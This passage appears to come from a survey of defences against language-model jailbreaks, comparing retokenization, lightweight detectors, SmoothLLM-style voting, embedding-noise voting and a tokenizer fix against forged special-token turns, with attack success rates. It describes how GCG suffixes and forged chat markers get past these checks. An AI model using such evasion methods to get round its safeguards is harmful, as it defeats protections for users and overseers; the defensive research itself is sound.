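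However, re-splitting is a weak response to an attack that the filter has already caught. Paraphrasing stopped far more of the attacks on Vicuna, and rejecting flagged prompts would stop them all. Re-splitting is much faster than paraphrasing, but speed matters less when only a small share of prompts needs treatment. Its remaining advantage is that it keeps every character, which could matter for harmless prompts that contain code or unusual names.

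A windowed filter also shows roughly where the strange text is, so the defender could re-split only that part. The model would then read the plain-language request in its usual tokens, as it did when it learned to refuse such requests. Jain and colleagues did not report testing a detector with re-splitting, and the later evaluations applied re-splitting without a detector.

The choice of detector would matter. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes one that needs very little compute, which finds disguised prompts by their average number of characters per token. Misspelled or encoded text usually breaks into short tokens, so its average is low. The detector might miss optimized suffixes, though, because GCG selects tokens directly and can select long ones. The suffix that Jain and colleagues print has a little over 100 characters in 20 tokens, or about five per token, which is similar to ordinary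 English.

### Voting over several versions of a prompt

A single random change may fail to break an attack, so a defender can randomly alter several copies of the prompt and take a majority vote on the replies. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for jailbreaks, using the random character changes described earlier. A judge labels each of the *N* replies as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives a reply chosen at random from the majority.

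Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could push GCG's success rate below 1%. In the original test of retokenization, about half of the attacks still worked at a dropout rate of 0.4. The setups differed, but the contrast fits the earlier evidence that a suffix works partly through its text.

If each altered copy defeats the attack independently with probability *d*, the vote succeeds with probability

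Σ C(*N*, *t*) *d*^*t* (1 − *d*)^(*N*−*t*), summed over every *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The same formula predicts what a vote over 11 random splits would do:

| Attack success on one split | After a vote over 11 splits |
|---|---|
| 18% (average of the 59 small models tested by Wang and colleagues) | 0.7% |
| 30% | 8% |
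| 52% (Vicuna and Guanaco at p = 0.4) | 55% |

A vote strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely, so it would have made the founding results slightly worse. It could also restore refusals when a model answers a plain harmful request on only a few splits, since the refusals would outnumber the answers. But the calculation assumes that a suffix is equally likely to work for every request on every split. If it always works for 18% of the requests and never for the others, voting changes nothing. None of these studies tested a vote over token-level splits.

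Voting also doesn't stop the model from misunderstanding harmless prompts, because the user still receives a reply to an altered copy. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on Vicuna-13B in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 7%, but the model's win rate on everyday instructions fell from 61.5% to 27.8%. Robey and colleagues had described only a small loss.

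Their own method, RESTA, adds random noise to the vectors that the model looks up for the user's message, without changing the text or the tokens. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens of its reply by a vote across ten noisy copies, then continues from the noise-free prompt. These first tokens usually determine whether the model refuses. With moderate noise, GCG succeeded 9% of the time and the win rate was 57.7%, but accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 47% to 31.4%.

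The same scheme could use random splits instead of noise, so that the model would read the canonical prompt for most of its reply. However, this may not work well. When Hase and colleagues combined the token-by-token vote with random character changes, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time and the win rate was 47.5%, so the type of disturbance evidently matters as much as the vote.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also argues that character changes can leave a model unable to understand ordinary questions, and proposes voting over paraphrases and similar rewrites instead. SmoothLLM, as described earlier, didn't help on average against the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected. A faithful paraphrase of a fluent jailbreak is still a jailbreak, and voting over seven rewritten copies didn't help on average either: the attack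 success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.0%.

### A tokenizer defence that leaves ordinary prompts alone

Some attacks on tokenization can be fixed without changing anything for ordinary users. For example, an attacker can type into a message the text of a special token, such as the one that opens a new turn, and a standard tokenizer will convert it into the real token. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) found in *Nameless Tokenization* that all 256 chat tokenizers they examined allowed this. The usual protective setting still left 56.6% of them vulnerable, because it missed many markers for tool use and reasoning.

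Their solution keeps each special token's number but removes the text that leads to it. The software that assembles the conversation inserts the numbers directly, while a separate encoder, which has no way to produce them, handles the users' messages. If *C* is the set of special token numbers and *E*(*t*) is the set of numbers the encoder produces for a message *t*, then

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*

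This holds by construction, so it doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will write. Across five tokenizer families, every attack-free test prompt kept the same tokens, and average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.9%.

The guarantee covers the token numbers but not the model's response to the text. On the two models with a tool format, the success rate of forged tool results fell from 33.1% to 7.4%. Forged user turns still succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%, and misspelled imitations of the markers worked about as well. The success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. As with optimized suffixes, part of the attack's effect came from text that the model could still read.

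Nameless tokenization can leave ordinary prompts untouched because the forbidden tokens are known in advance and users don't need to produce them. An optimized suffix, however, uses the same tokens as ordinary text. The words "instruct" and "tutorial" in Jain and colleagues' suffix are harmless in most prompts, and the harmful effect comes only from a particular combination that differs for each attack. The defender can't list those combinations in advance, so retokenization has to disturb harmless text as well as the attack, unless a detector can tell them apart.
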